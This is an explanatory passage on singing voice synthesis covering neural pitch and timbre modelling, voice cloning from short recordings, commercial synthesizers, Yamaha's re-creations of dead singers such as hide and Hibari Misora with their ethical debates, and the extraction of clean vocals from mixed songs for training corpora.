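The network does not have to learn pitch from nothing, because the score already contains the note. It predicts only the singer's deviation from it:

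log F0 = note pitch + deviation

If the note is A3 (220 Hz) and the network predicts a deviation of −15 cents (a cent is a hundredth of a semitone), the result is about 218 Hz. The same deviation works on a note the singer never recorded. Without this step, Sinsy's typical pitch error was 264 cents, more than two and a half semitones, and some phrases seemed to follow a different tune. With it, the error fell to 80 cents, and to 74 once the network also passed the note pitch directly to one of its inner layers.

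**A vocoder produces the waveform.** Sinsy's vocoder generates the pitched component of the voice from a regular wave at the predicted F0 and the breathy component from noise, then adds the two. Because the regular wave already has the right pitch, the vocoder can produce notes outside the range of the corpus.

### What training does

At the start, the network's weights are random and its output is useless. Training compares the prediction for each frame with a measurement of the real singing. In its simplest form, the error, or loss, is

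loss = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₖ |ŷₜₖ − yₜₖ|

where T is the number of frames, yₜₖ is the k-th measurement of the real voice in frame t, and ŷₜₖ is the network's prediction. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Sinsy's version uses squared differences, gives less weight to measurements that vary a lot, and also compares how fast each measurement changes, so that a long note does not jitter.

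This kind of loss can make the voice sound dull again, because a singer may perform the same phrase in several ways, and the single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. Neural networks have less of this problem than HMMs because they take much more context into account, but Pan and colleagues still describe over-smoothing as typical of one common family of neural synthesizers. DiffSinger introduced one remedy to the field, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and turns it into a spectrogram step by step, guided by the score.

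Flow matching, a close relative that SoulX-Singer uses, is easier to write down. Take a real spectrogram x and a sheet of random noise ε, and mix them in some proportion s:

z = (1 − s) · ε + s · x

The network takes z, s and the score as input and predicts x − ε, the direction from the noise to the singing. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual directions. To synthesize, the engine starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. The network still averages, but only over directions at each step, and the random starting point helps determine which plausible performance comes out. The result can therefore have the sharp detail of a single performance.

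### The singer's habits, good and bad

A learned model picks up where to place vibrato from the singer's recordings, whereas a fragment library leaves that decision to the user. Sinsy isolates vibrato by subtracting a smoothed copy of the pitch curve from the original, then learns the remainder. An earlier method that described vibrato only by its width and speed produced worse pitch curves and got lower ratings from listeners, partly because it could not start the oscillation at the right moment. Keeping vibrato separate also lets the user strengthen or weaken it afterwards.

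Timing improves in a similar way. Hono and colleagues compared predicted note lengths with those in real singing and found a typical error of about 79 milliseconds for the older statistical method and 64 for the neural network. The gain is modest, and an error of 64 milliseconds is still long enough to hear.

Timbre also changes with pitch, because singers open their mouths and tighten their vocal folds as they go up. A sample-based synthesizer captures this only if its library has a recording at a nearby pitch, but a neural model receives the note as an input and can learn how the spectral envelope changes with it. When Sinsy's inner layer was given the note pitch, the error in the spectral envelope fell from 5.63 to 5.42 decibels, and the error in pitch also fell.

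A model trained on a singer's recordings also learns the singer's faults. Hono and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second singer, who performed the same 70 songs partly out of tune, and the model learned to sing out of tune. Of the several corrections they tried, listeners preferred one that pulled the predicted pitch towards the written note during training. It also flattened some of the small pitch movements that belonged to that singer, so the better tuning made the imitation less faithful. None of the corrected voices scored as well as the first singer's, though the comparison is rough because the voices differ and the ratings come from separate tests.

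Some sounds remain hard to learn from a score. Hono and colleagues leave shouting and growling to future work because they are difficult to label and measure.

### What the corpus must contain

Training requires the phoneme and note being sung at every moment of each recording. The corpus must therefore include unaccompanied singing, the score and the lyrics. Sinsy aligns these using statistical models closely related to the HMM, so the older method is still used for labelling.

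Matching syllables to notes is harder when their numbers differ. If a composer sets "everything" to two notes, a program that assigns syllables from left to right puts "ev" on the first note and "rything" on the second. Nakamura and colleagues wrote a rule that divides the syllables according to the number of letters under each note. In the opposite case, which is common in pop, one syllable is held over several notes. *VocalRender* handles this by listing each syllable next to all of its notes in a single sequence. It also doesn't use phoneme durations. The model generates the song a short piece at a time and determines when to stop.

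This freedom reduces pitch accuracy. On newly released songs, VocalRender hit the right pitch 63% of the time, compared with 70% for SoulX-Singer, which takes an explicit length for every note. Yet listeners in a side-by-side test rated VocalRender 0.42 points more natural.

In 2021, Hono and colleagues wrote that a typical singing corpus contained one or two hours of recordings, compared with more than 20 hours for a single-speaker speech system, because of copyright and the cost of recording and labelling. Labelling kept corpora small, apart from experiments such as DeepSinger, which gathered its singing from the web. SoulX-Singer automates the labelling. Speech recognisers transcribe the words with their times, another model transcribes the notes, and the program compares the words with the published lyrics. It corrects wrong words and discards any sample with missing or extra ones. Singing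 voice conversion needs no score, so it avoids the labelling problem.

### A new voice from two minutes of singing

A network trained on one singer has to learn everything about singing from that person's recordings, including how a "k" sounds and how pitch moves between notes. Most of this is common to all singers, so a model trained on many singers can learn it once and then needs only enough data from a new singer to learn how that voice differs. Researchers had tried this with HMMs, for example in *Integration of Speaker and Pitch Adaptive Training for HMM-Based Singing Voice Synthesis* (Shirota, Nakamura and colleagues, 2014), and neural networks made it much easier.

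*Data Efficient Voice Cloning for Neural Singing Synthesis* (Blaauw, Bonada and Daido, 2019) describes a network that predicts each frame from the frames before it, the phoneme, the pitch and a singer embedding of 16 numbers. Training on many singers gives each one an embedding. To add a singer, the program creates a new random embedding and continues training on the new recordings. It adjusts the whole network along with the embedding, because earlier work on speech had found that this gave a closer likeness than adjusting the embedding alone. With so little data, a network soon starts to memorise the recordings, so training stops early, after 4,000 updates, compared with about 800,000 in the original training.

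The many-singer corpora consisted of "pseudo singing", phrases on a nearly constant pitch with even rhythm and loudness, much like the material in the script for a fragment library. The Japanese corpus had 35 singers with about 15 minutes each, and the English one had 13 with about 32 minutes each.

Nineteen people then compared pairs of unaccompanied clips and chose the one closer to a recording of the real singer. The cloned voice of a Japanese woman used 1 minute 49 seconds of pseudo singing, and listeners preferred it to a model trained from scratch on almost 15 minutes of her voice. The cloned voice of an English-singing man used 3 minutes 31 seconds of natural singing from two songs, and it did about as well as a model trained on 89 minutes from 39 songs. In both tests, nobody preferred a model trained from scratch on the small samples.

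The cloned Japanese voice probably did better because its base model was trained on far more singing in total. For one English-singing woman, about two minutes of natural singing made a better clone than about two minutes of pseudo singing, a result directly relevant to cloning from existing recordings. Blaauw and colleagues suggest that people over-pronounce when they sing on a level pitch.

The experiment was easier than cloning a singer outright, though. The pitch and timing of every clip came from the real recording, so the network only had to supply the timbre. Each test used clean recordings of one or a few target voices. For the natural songs, somebody had to correct the phoneme labels by hand.

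Seven years later, a few seconds can be enough, with no further training on the singer. The price is an enormous base corpus.

| System | Singing in the base corpus | New singer's recording | Training on the new singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaauw and colleagues, Japanese | about 9 hours | 1 min 49 s | 4,000 updates |
| Blaauw and colleagues, English | about 7 hours | 3 min 31 s | 4,000 updates |
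| SoulX-Singer | 42,000 hours | one short clip | none |
| VocalRender | 2,300 hours | 2 to 8 seconds | none |

VocalRender's corpus includes synthetic singing from a collection of songs made with the music generator Suno. A larger version of the model was trained on 5,600 hours of audio.

SoulX-Singer's test covered 50 singers, 25 in Mandarin and 25 in English, none of whom appeared in the training data of any tested system. A speaker-recognition model compared embeddings of each copy and the original, with 1 as a perfect match. SoulX-Singer scored 0.922 in Mandarin and 0.914 in English, while TCSinger, a system from 2024, scored 0.822 and 0.729. These scores are useful for ranking systems but hard to interpret on their own, because there is no matching figure for two real recordings of the same person. A program that predicts listeners' ratings gave the synthetic English singing 4.26 and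 the real singing 4.57. The gap was smaller in Mandarin, with 4.37 for the synthetic singing and 4.45 for the real singing.

VocalRender reached a similarity of 0.919 on new songs, practically the same as SoulX-Singer on that test. Its clip came from the song it had to sing, which must have helped. An eight-second clip may contain only one or two long notes, so it provides plenty of information about timbre but little about where the singer tends to use vibrato.

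Several minutes of recordings and some extra training should still help with such habits, but recent papers concentrate on the zero-shot case. *CoMelSinger* (2025) compares six ways of fine-tuning a singing model when data are scarce. The best method overall updated only 4.81% of the weights. It beat the methods that updated all of them, which seem to have memorised the data or become unstable. Blaauw and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping training early. *CoMelSinger* compared training methods, not amounts of data, so its results don't show how many minutes of recordings a new voice needs.

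### Commercial voices

Commercial developers had large fragment libraries and customers who used them, so they combined the methods. Kenmochi, lead author of the published accounts of Vocaloid, also co-wrote *A singing style modeling system for singing voice synthesizers* (Saino, Tachibana and Kenmochi, 2010). The system uses HMMs to learn a singer's melodic and loudness habits, then passes the resulting curves to another synthesizer, which may be a fragment engine, to produce the sound.

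Synthesizer V, from the Tokyo company Dreamtonics, appeared in 2018 with what the company calls Standard voices. According to Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, these join recorded fragments in the traditional way and use a neural vocoder to improve the sound. SynthV Wiki's *Press Release Synthesizer V AI Lineup* dates the announcement of voices learned from a corpus to October 2020 and describes an editor that lets users switch between the two kinds.

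Some of the learned voices were trained on recordings made for the older fragment libraries. According to SynthV Wiki, the developers announced in December 2021 that they had trained AI versions of six voices, including Chiyu and Haiyi, on the Standard recordings. The new versions could sing in Mandarin, Japanese and English. A fragment library cannot easily do that, because it has no recordings of sounds that the singer's language lacks. A model trained on many singers can learn those sounds from the others. It probably learns phrasing from them too, since recordings sung at a level pitch contain little of it.

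Vocaloid 6 likewise supports both learned voices, which Yamaha calls VOCALOID:AI, and fragment libraries from earlier versions. Yamaha demonstrated the technology in 2019 with a synthetic version of Hibari Misora, a Japanese singer who died in 1989. Daido, who co-wrote the 2019 cloning study, worked in Yamaha's sound processing group, but the study does not describe the product.

Learned voices are easier to record. In the forum thread *Create a new voice?*, a Synthesizer V user says that travel restrictions kept the singer behind the voice Eleanor Forte from going to Japan to record a Standard library, and that the project went ahead as an AI voice because she could record at home without supervision. The account is second-hand, but it is plausible because a neural network tolerates more variation between takes than an engine that joins recorded fragments.

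Sound On Sound's *Dreamtonics' upcoming Synthesizer V Studio 2 Pro* (2025) describes the program's voices as recorded and licensed from real singers, and Mixdown's *Dreamtonics’ Synthesizer V Studio 2 Pro is an AI vocal tool* reports that this applies to all of them. Other companies also make voices for the program. Walden (2025), in *Eclipsed Sounds Galenaia & Hxvoc*, reviews the work of a small American team that made Solaria with the singer Emma Rowley and Galenaia with the Spanish soprano Laura Gómez.

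Mixdown also reports that Kanru Hua, who runs Dreamtonics, claims Synthesizer V's singing was rated as natural as real voices in testing. Hua has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is believable. On one set of Mandarin songs, the program that predicts listeners' ratings gave VocalRender and the real singer the same score, 4.59.

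## Synthetic voices made from a singer's old recordings

Nearly all the commercial voices described so far come from singers who recorded for the purpose. Yamaha's Hibari Misora voice, made from existing recordings, is an exception. Japanese fans, and later Yamaha itself, had already applied synthesizer methods to such recordings. Yamaha did so because the singers were dead.

### Manual Vocaloid and UTAU

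The fans cut single sounds and syllables out of an existing vocal track by hand, moved each one to a new pitch and lined them up to fit a different song. They called this *jinriki bōkaroido*, which means manual or human-powered Vocaloid.

A programmer called Ameya or Ayame, who was not a specialist in synthetic voices, made one from existing recordings with Audacity, an audio editor, and Melodyne, a program for correcting pitch. The work was slow, so Ameya wrote a tool for it and announced the tool on the Japanese video site Niconico in January 2008. The early version could only adjust the timing and loudness of each sound. Within about two months it could also stretch sounds and bend their pitch, and Ameya had named it UTAU, Japanese for "to sing".

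UTAU is a small sample-based synthesizer. Its voicebank is a folder of sound files. When the user writes "ka" on a note, the program finds the file with that name, shifts it to the right pitch and places it according to a text file of timings.

The simplest voicebanks contain one recording per syllable. This works tolerably in Japanese because most syllables are a consonant and a vowel, and there are only about a hundred basic ones. But to sing "aka", the program has to join "a" to "ka" at the transition from the vowel to the "k", which a diphone would keep intact. More elaborate voicebanks therefore contain recordings of each syllable together with the vowel before it. They need about seven times as many samples, presumably because a syllable can follow any of the five Japanese vowels, an "n" or silence. A patient fan might find a hundred syllables in a handful of songs, but finding 700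 samples would be much harder.

Anybody with a CD could make a voicebank this way without asking the singer. Ameya once built one from a voice actor's CD, but decided in May 2008 to stop using people's recordings without permission. UTAU became popular largely because users could put their own voices into it, and professionals also recorded for it. For example, Sherman (2011) reported in *Tomoko Kaneda Voices Virtual UTAU Singer* that a magazine had arranged for the voice actress Tomoko Kaneda to perform a new UTAU character. But the program still accepts any sound file, and fans often make voicebanks from clips of actors and singers.

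### Why songs make a poor fragment library

For the early Vocaloid libraries, Yamaha recorded the transitions between sounds using scripts that made no sense as language. In Yamaha's *VOCALOID 20th Anniversary Special Interview With "Developers"* (2024), Masafumi Yoshida, who directed many of the recordings, compares the lines to magic spells. The scripts could include any pair of sounds the engine needed, however rare, whereas a singer's old recordings contain rare pairs only by chance.

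A song might contain about 1,000 transitions from one sound to the next, roughly what 300 words of English would give. A pair of sounds that makes up 0.01% of all transitions would then occur about once in ten songs. Bonada Sanjaume's scripted library would hold that pair in 12 settings, so by this rough estimate, matching that coverage would take at least 120 songs. Some pairs are much rarer. In the English lyrics that Bonada and colleagues counted, the 344 rarest pairs together made up only 0.1% of transitions, an average of about 0.0003% each.

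| Share of all transitions | Times in one song | Songs needed for 12 examples | Chance that ten songs lack the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% ("e" to "s" in Spanish, the most common pair) | 23 | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1 | 12 | below 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 120 | 37% |
| 0.0003% | 0.003 | about 4,000 | 97% |

The last column assumes that pairs occur at random. A pair that makes up 0.01% of transitions has a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of not appearing in 10,000 transitions.

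These figures are optimistic. A chorus repeats the same words on the same notes, so a song has fewer than 1,000 useful transitions. Twelve examples are also unlikely to cover the 12 settings, because the composer chose the pitches and the singer chose how loudly to sing them. Some examples will be unusable. In an interview in the University of Tsukuba's *MAST vol.16* (2015), Kenmochi explains that Vocaloid's engine was designed for a clean voice until the fourth version. He says it could not produce a growl because the vocal folds do not vibrate normally and the software cannot measure the pitch properly. A fragment growled in a rock song would probably have caused the same problem. Unless the record company has kept the vocal on a separate track, somebody also has to remove the instruments first.

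### Hitoshi Ueki: a library borrowed from his son

Hitoshi Ueki, a Japanese comedian, actor and singer, died in 2007 at 80. A synthetic version of his voice, Ueki-loid, appeared in public in April 2012, when the composer Hideki Matsutake showed a video of a computer-animated Ueki at a Niconico event. According to *Uekiloid Video Revives Hitoshi Ueki's Music Career After Death* (Ransom, 2012), this was the first use of Vocaloid to re-create a dead person's voice.

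The details of the method come from the Vocal Synthesizer Wiki, a fan site, so they are less certain than those of Yamaha's later projects. The developers made an ordinary voice library from the voice of Ueki's eldest son, Kouichi Hiro. They then worked out a mathematical function for the difference between the two men's voices and applied it to the library.

Suppose the father's "a" is 6 decibels stronger around 3,000 Hz than the son's. A simple function of this kind could add 6 decibels at that frequency to every fragment of the son's "a", even in combinations with consonants that are missing from the father's recordings. The father's records then need to contain only one usable example of each sound, a few dozen in all, instead of hundreds of sound pairs at several pitches. However, the consonants, transitions and accent remain largely the son's. A close relative is a sensible choice because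 his voice and pronunciation are presumably closer to the original.

Even so, according to the wiki, much of the phonetic information in the old tracks could not be recovered, and the result was mostly the sound of the Vocaloid engine. Many listeners still thought it resembled Ueki. The voice was private and licensed to a company called Music Airport, and the planned album never came out. It is unclear who supplied the old recordings. The son lent his own voice, which implies that at least one family member consented.

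### hide and "Co Gal"

The musician hide, who wrote his name in lower case, was the guitarist of the rock band X Japan and also sang solo. He died in May 1998, shortly before he was due to record the song "Co Gal". He had written the words and music and made a demo. SoraNews24 reports that he had also finished the backing tracks, but that the only vocals he left were nonsense syllables, "ba ba ba ba", which are still audible in the released version. That is compatible with Vocaloidism's *VOCALOID Engine Used for Vocals in Upcoming hide Album* (2014), which mentions a demo with rough vocals, unfit for release.

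Universal Music Japan asked Yamaha to supply the missing voice. Yamaha (2014) says it analysed a "massive amount of digital vocal data" that hide had recorded in his lifetime and extracted the samples it needed. According to Loo, in *X Japan's hide Releases 'Last Song' With Vocaloid*, the samples came from songs hide had already released. Both can be true if Universal supplied the separate vocal tracks of those songs, which is likely because it commissioned the work, though neither account confirms this. SoraNews24 adds that the technicians used singing from near the end of his life, which would have kept the voice fairly consistent but left a smaller corpus.

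Yamaha had an advantage over anyone building a general voice library, because it only needed the pairs in the lyrics of one song, "Co Gal". By the estimate above, a song contains only about one transition from the rarest 0.1%, so missing pairs were probably a smaller problem than fragments with the wrong pitch or delivery.

The work still took about two years. The musician I.N.A., who had worked with hide in X Japan and on his solo records, told SoraNews24 that the early versions did not sound like hide at all and that he thought they could not be released. Yamaha ran the synthesized singing through a separate process that changes voice quality, to bring it closer to the original. I.N.A. then reworked the result, adding breaths and other small sounds. The accounts don't break down the two years by step, but they show that joining the samples was not enough, and that someone who knew the singer's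 voice well had to judge and correct the output.

A person who heard the song before its release told a Japanese newspaper that it was "unmistakably his voice", according to Loo. This is weak evidence because the listener was anonymous and knew whose voice it was meant to be. Nobody seems to have run a controlled listening test. The album, also called "Co Gal", came out in December 2014 and reached number two on the weekly Japanese chart.

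The record company commissioned the voice, and the family evidently approved. Hiroshi Matsumoto, hide's younger brother and manager, welcomed the song as completing the solo album hide had planned. According to the Vocal Synthesizer Wiki, neither Yamaha nor Universal ever sold the voice library.

### Hibari Misora and VOCALOID:AI

By 2019, Yamaha could synthesize singing with a learned model instead of a fragment library. The Japanese broadcaster NHK led a project to have Hibari Misora perform a new song, "Arekara", for the thirtieth anniversary of her death. Misora was one of Japan's most popular singers for four decades and had recorded more than 1,500 songs when she died in 1989. Yamaha provided the synthetic singing and speaking voice, and NHK showed the performance with a 3D video image of Misora on 29 September 2019.

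Yamaha trained a neural network on songs and speech recorded during her lifetime. The songs included backing music, which Yamaha suppressed before training. In 1,500 songs, a pair of sounds that makes up 0.01% of transitions would occur about 150 times, and a neural network can work without an example of every pair.

*ヤマハのAI歌声合成*, a set of slides by two of the engineers, 大道 (Daido) and 久湊 (Hisaminato), describes how VOCALOID:AI predicts the singing for a score that was not in its training data. The model takes the melody into account, so "re" can sound different in do-re-mi and mi-re-do. It does not account for the accompaniment, the period or the purpose of the performance, so people had to supply these.

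They could do so before training, by choosing which recordings to use, and during synthesis, by giving the model a list of numbers representing the style of a particular song, much as a singer embedding represents a voice. Yasushi Akimoto, who wrote the lyrics of "Arekara", had asked for the feeling of Misora returning after thirty years and singing to each listener individually. The engineers drew up a chronology of her career and took his request to mean the rich, gentle voice of her last years. They also compared training on a sad ballad with training on tapes of Misora reading to her son, and found that the material changed the mood of the synthetic voice.

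According to a blogger's summary of the year-long project (takorine-and, 2024), critics found an early version of the voice accurate but lacking in human warmth, and the breakthrough came when the team identified the singer's unusual higher harmonics. This second-hand account is plausible, because learned models tend to average out fine detail, which could include strong upper harmonics.

According to the blog, the recordings came from NHK and the record companies. The tapes of Misora reading to her son must have come from her family or with its help, so her heirs evidently cooperated with the project. As with Ueki and hide, nobody could ask the singer for permission, and laws on dead performers vary by country.

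"Arekara" came out on CD in December 2019, and the synthetic Misora appeared in *Kōhaku Uta Gassen*, NHK's New Year's Eve music show. Public response was mixed. ISPR's *NHK, Yamaha use AI to bring back late Japanese singer* (2020), a repost of a Japan Times report, notes the ethical questions the performance raised. The strongest public criticism came after the show, from a celebrity who called the performance blasphemy.

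Daido and Hisaminato asked what people felt the project had profaned, and considered the dignity of life, the dignity of the person, and respect for art. They argued that NHK's September documentary had dealt with these worries by explaining the technology, showing its makers' attitude, and preparing viewers to enjoy the result as a re-creation. The New Year's Eve audience presumably got much less of this. The two engineers promised that Yamaha would always protect all three values, and said they wanted people to make music with AI. The ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) later invited members of the project to a panel on using AI to "revive" people.

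Explaining a synthetic performance well can make it less eerie, but it does not answer the objection that the singer had no say in it. That objection is stronger for Misora than for hide, because hide wrote "Co Gal" himself and meant to release it, whereas Akimoto wrote the words of "Arekara" three decades after Misora's death.

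## Extracting a clean vocal from a finished song

Yamaha had to suppress the backing music on Hibari Misora's records before it could train a model on her voice. Anyone who starts from released songs has to do the same, but removing the instruments is only part of the job. Before a song is released, engineers process the lead vocal, add other voices and instruments, and then process the whole mix.

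Morocutti, Karystinaios and Widmer (2026), in *Restore, Separate, Restore*, describe this history with a formula:

y = d(m(f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₙ(sₙ)))

Here s₁ is the raw recording of one part, such as the lead vocal, and f₁ is the effects an engineer applied to it. These may include equalization (strengthening some frequencies and weakening others), compression (evening out the loudness) and reverberation. The other parts have their own effects. Mastering, m, is the final processing of the mix, d is any later damage, such as from MP3 encoding, and y is the song that listeners hear.

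An ideal corpus would contain s₁, the singer's unprocessed vocal. Source separation splits a mixed recording into its parts, but it reverses only the adding together of the tracks. Even a perfect separator would return f₁(s₁), the vocal with the engineer's processing still applied.

### Splitting a song into parts

Early separation programs relied on general assumptions, such as that an instrument repeats a small set of spectra. *SubRoformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states that such assumptions often fail for real music. In the 2010s researchers turned to neural networks, which learn what voices and instruments sound like from songs whose parts are available as separate recordings.

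Many separators convert the song into a spectrogram that also records the phase of each wave. A network then estimates a mask, which has one number for every combination of moment and frequency. Multiplying each point in the spectrogram by its number gives the estimated voice.

Suppose the voice contributes 6 at one point and a guitar contributes 2. The mixture is 8, and a mask value of 0.75 recovers the 6. Waves can also cancel each other. If the guitar contributes −4, the mixture is 2, and the mask value has to be 3. A mask limited to values between 0 and 1 cannot do this, so current separators allow larger values and also let the mask shift the phase. If the guitar contributes −6, the mixture is 0, and no mask can recover the voice.

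Other separators, such as the first versions of Demucs, predict the waveform directly, and later versions of Demucs combine both approaches.

*The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (Magron, Serizel and Douwes, 2026) describes how researchers train BSRNN, a mask-based system. The usual dataset, MUSDB18-HQ, has 150 songs, each with separate tracks for vocals, bass, drums and everything else. Researchers train on 86 songs, use 14 to monitor progress and keep 50 for testing. For each training example, a program takes three-second pieces of the four parts from different songs, changes their loudness at random and adds them together. The network estimates one part from the mixture, and training reduces the difference between that estimate and the real track. The mixtures are cacophonous, but they turn 86 songs into a practically endless supply of examples. Morocutti and colleagues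 got their best results by starting with 90% of examples mixed this way and gradually reducing that share to zero.

BSRNN splits the spectrogram into frequency bands, then alternates between processing each band over time and processing all the bands together at each moment. BS-RoFormer does the same with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Many current separators build on BS-RoFormer.

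### Scoring the result

The standard measure of separation is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in decibels:

SDR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ s² / Σ (s − ŝ)² )

The real vocal is s, the estimate is ŝ, and both sums run over all the samples of the recording. If a vocal has only four samples, 3, −4, 5 and 0, and the estimate is 3, −2, 5 and 1, the energy of the vocal is 9 + 16 + 25 + 0 = 50. The errors are 0, 2, 0 and 1, with an energy of 5. The ratio of the two energies is 10, so the SDR is 10 dB. At 20 dB the error would have a hundredth of the vocal's energy.

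Researchers often compute the score for each second of a song, take the median for each song, and then take the median of those values across the 50 test songs. Details vary between papers. *Real-Time Music Source Separation on a Low-Power Audio DSP* (2026) applies two common versions of the formula to the same output and finds differences of up to 1.33 dB for a single part.

Spleeter, released in 2019, was the first widely used open separator, according to *Beyond SDR* (2026). The table gives published vocal scores for later systems on the MUSDB18-HQ test songs.

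| Year | System | Vocal SDR, standard training songs only | Vocal SDR, extra training songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hybrid Demucs | 8.35 dB | 8.75 dB |
| 2023 | BSRNN | 10.01 dB | 10.47 dB |
| 2024 | BS-RoFormer | 10.66 dB | 12.72 dB |
| 2026 | BS-RoFormer with repeated refinement | 11.62 dB | – |

With the standard training songs, the error has fallen in five years from about 15% of the voice's energy to about 7%. SubRoFormer, by Wu and colleagues, may have lowered it further, since it averages 10.63 dB over all four parts, compared with 9.80 dB for BS-RoFormer. Training on more songs can help a great deal. BS-RoFormer gained 2 dB from extra songs, which numbered 500 according to *Diff-VS* (Hung, Vogl and colleagues, 2026).

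Small differences in the table mean little. Magron and colleagues rebuilt BSRNN as faithfully as they could and reached 9.14 dB instead of the published 10.01, although a version with their own improvements reached 10.66. The refinement method comes from *Iterative Audio Separation with Mixture Consistency via MIMO Model Extension* (Ikemiya, Liao and Mitsufuji, 2026). It feeds the estimated parts back into the network, which corrects them over three rounds, and forces them to add up to the original song. The paper's retrained BS-RoFormer scored 11.40 dB without refinement, so refinement added only about 0.2 dB. *Beyond SDR* notes that the three best systems in a 2023 contest were within 0.79 dB of each other, with no clear ranking by ear.

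SDR also does not capture leakage between phrases, where the vocal track should be silent. A voice model may learn any guitar that leaks into these gaps as part of the singer's voice. Ikemiya and colleagues measured this leakage separately. Refinement reduced it by about 10 dB, to a tenth of its former energy, on the MUSDB18-HQ songs, but by just over 1 dB on songs from another collection.

Hung and colleagues' generative separator is a diffusion model guided by the mixture instead of a musical score. Its SDR was 10.88 dB, slightly below the 11.11 dB of SCNet, a conventional separator trained on the same number of extra songs, but it did better on a measure that tracks listeners' judgements. A generative model can fill gaps in the vocal with plausible detail, which lowers SDR if it differs from the original. The cleaner sound is useful for training a voice clone, but some of the added detail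 presumably comes from other singers in the separator's training data, so it could make the clone sound slightly less like the target singer.

### Other voices in the song

A standard separator puts every voice into one "vocals" track. In pop, that track often contains the lead singer, a second take of the same line (doubling) and harmonies, sometimes sung by other people. A voice model trained on it learns a blend of these parts. *YingMusic-SVC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that pitch-tracking (F0) software may follow a harmony instead of the lead, causing unstable timbre and audible breaks in pitch.

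Voices are hard to separate because they sound similar and often sing at the same time. In *Lead Vocal Separation from Vocal Ensemble Mixtures Using Phoneme Alignment*, Narahata, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave a separator for a cappella music the timing of the lead singer's phonemes. This helped more than indicating only when the lead was singing, and the advantage seemed larger when fewer of the other voices shared the lead's phoneme. A doubled vocal is therefore probably close to the worst case, since both takes have the same words, melody and singer. A leftover double blurs the sound, but it should damage a voice model less than another singer's voice would, because it comes from the right person.

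Chen and colleagues at Giant Network trained a separator for this problem on about 3,600 multitrack songs, 250 hours in total. That is roughly 40 times as many songs as the standard training set has. The separator splits a finished song into lead vocal, backing vocals and instruments. During training, additional networks are trained to distinguish separated tracks from real ones, and the separator learns to make that difficult.

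They tested it as part of a singing voice conversion system. Ten listeners rated 20 converted clips in each condition, and a speech recogniser was used to count wrongly transcribed characters.

| Vocal given to the converter | Naturalness, 1 to 5 | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original lead track | 4.26 | 9.3% |
| Lead and backing vocals together | 3.31 | 15.9% |
| Lead extracted by the separator | 3.91 | 18.9% |

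The separator restored about 60% of the naturalness lost to the backing vocals, but the words became even harder to recognise. It may have removed some of the lead singer's consonants. The comparison is slightly unfair to the separator, which apparently worked on the full mix, while the middle condition had no instruments. The test also measures damage to the song being converted, so it is only indirect evidence about recordings used to build a voice model.

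Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach in *SingNet* and discard difficult passages. They collected about 3,000 hours of singing, 2,629 of them from songs on the internet. One program detects simultaneous pitches and drops any clip in which people sing together. Another predicts how listeners would rate each clip and keeps only those above 3 out of 5. This works well for a large general corpus, which can always take in more songs. Discarding clips is a greater loss with a single singer, whose records may have harmonies in every chorus.

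Singers in a group also take turns. *Line-Level Singer Diarization in Multi-Member Pop Songs* (2026) describes a system that extracts the lead vocal, calculates an embedding for each line, and groups lines that seem to come from the same person. Before grouping, it subtracts the song's average embedding, because the production affects all the voices in the same way and would otherwise mask their differences. About 11% of the lines in one test collection were too short for an embedding or silent after separation, so the system gave them to the singer of the nearest usable line. The complete system scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. A corpus for one member built this way would therefore contain some of the other members' singing.

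### Reverberation, effects and pitch correction

Reverberation adds thousands of faint, delayed copies of the voice. On a spectrogram each sound smears into the next, so an "s" continues under the following vowel. A voice model trained on such recordings learns the reverberation as part of the voice, and its output sounds distant even in a mix that should be dry. Separators usually leave the reverberation in place because the vocal tracks they were trained on include it. Recent corpora therefore use a second network to remove it. *SoulX-Singer* extracts the lead vocal and then runs a dereverberation model, and *VocalRender* uses a similar pair. However, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *R2-SVC* that existing methods may not remove leftover harmonies, echo and reverberation without a loss of quality, and they train their conversion model to tolerate them instead.

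Equalization changes the spectral envelope and with it the timbre. If an engineer has raised frequencies around 3,000 Hz by 4 dB, the model learns that boost as part of the singer's voice. Compression reduces the difference between loud and soft notes, so the model learns an unnaturally even delivery.

*Summary of The Inaugural Music Source Restoration Challenge* (Zang, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which five teams used software to undo such effects and recover the raw recordings of eight types of part from professionally mixed songs. The score compares spectrograms at several resolutions and is also in decibels, but it is not SDR. Vocals averaged 1.17 dB, compared with 4.59 dB for bass, and the best team reached only 1.56 dB on vocals. Audio engineers also rated the results on a separate set of damaged recordings, including early wax cylinders and radio broadcasts. They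 gave the winning team 4.24 out of 5 for isolating the parts and 3.39 for removing effects and damage.

Morocutti and colleagues attribute the gap to masking, which can strengthen or weaken what is in the mixture but cannot rebuild detail that processing has destroyed. They added a network that generates the restored sound directly, and trained it on the separator's actual mistakes. The score for vocals rose negligibly, from 1.49 to 1.54 dB.

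For a clone of a well-known singer, these failures matter less than one would expect from the numbers, because the public knows the singer's voice from processed recordings. Inconsistency between records is probably a bigger problem. A singer's first album may be dry and bright and the fifth dark and heavily compressed, and a model trained on both may average them into a voice that matches neither.

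Zang and colleagues do not include pitch correction in their list of effects, and none of the restoration systems described here tries to reverse it. Correction software moves the sung pitch towards the written note and can flatten slides and vibrato. If a synthesizer learned melodic habits from corrected recordings, some of what it learned would come from the software. Undoing the correction would mean guessing what the singer originally sang, since a finished song contains only the corrected version. Voice conversion is less affected because the new performer supplies the melody.

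### Missing and wrong lyrics

The lyrics that a score-based synthesizer needs for training are often unreliable. Those on music websites may belong to another song, leave out lines or be mistimed by seconds. If the model learns from a wrong line, it associates the sound of one phoneme with another and pronounces words less clearly.

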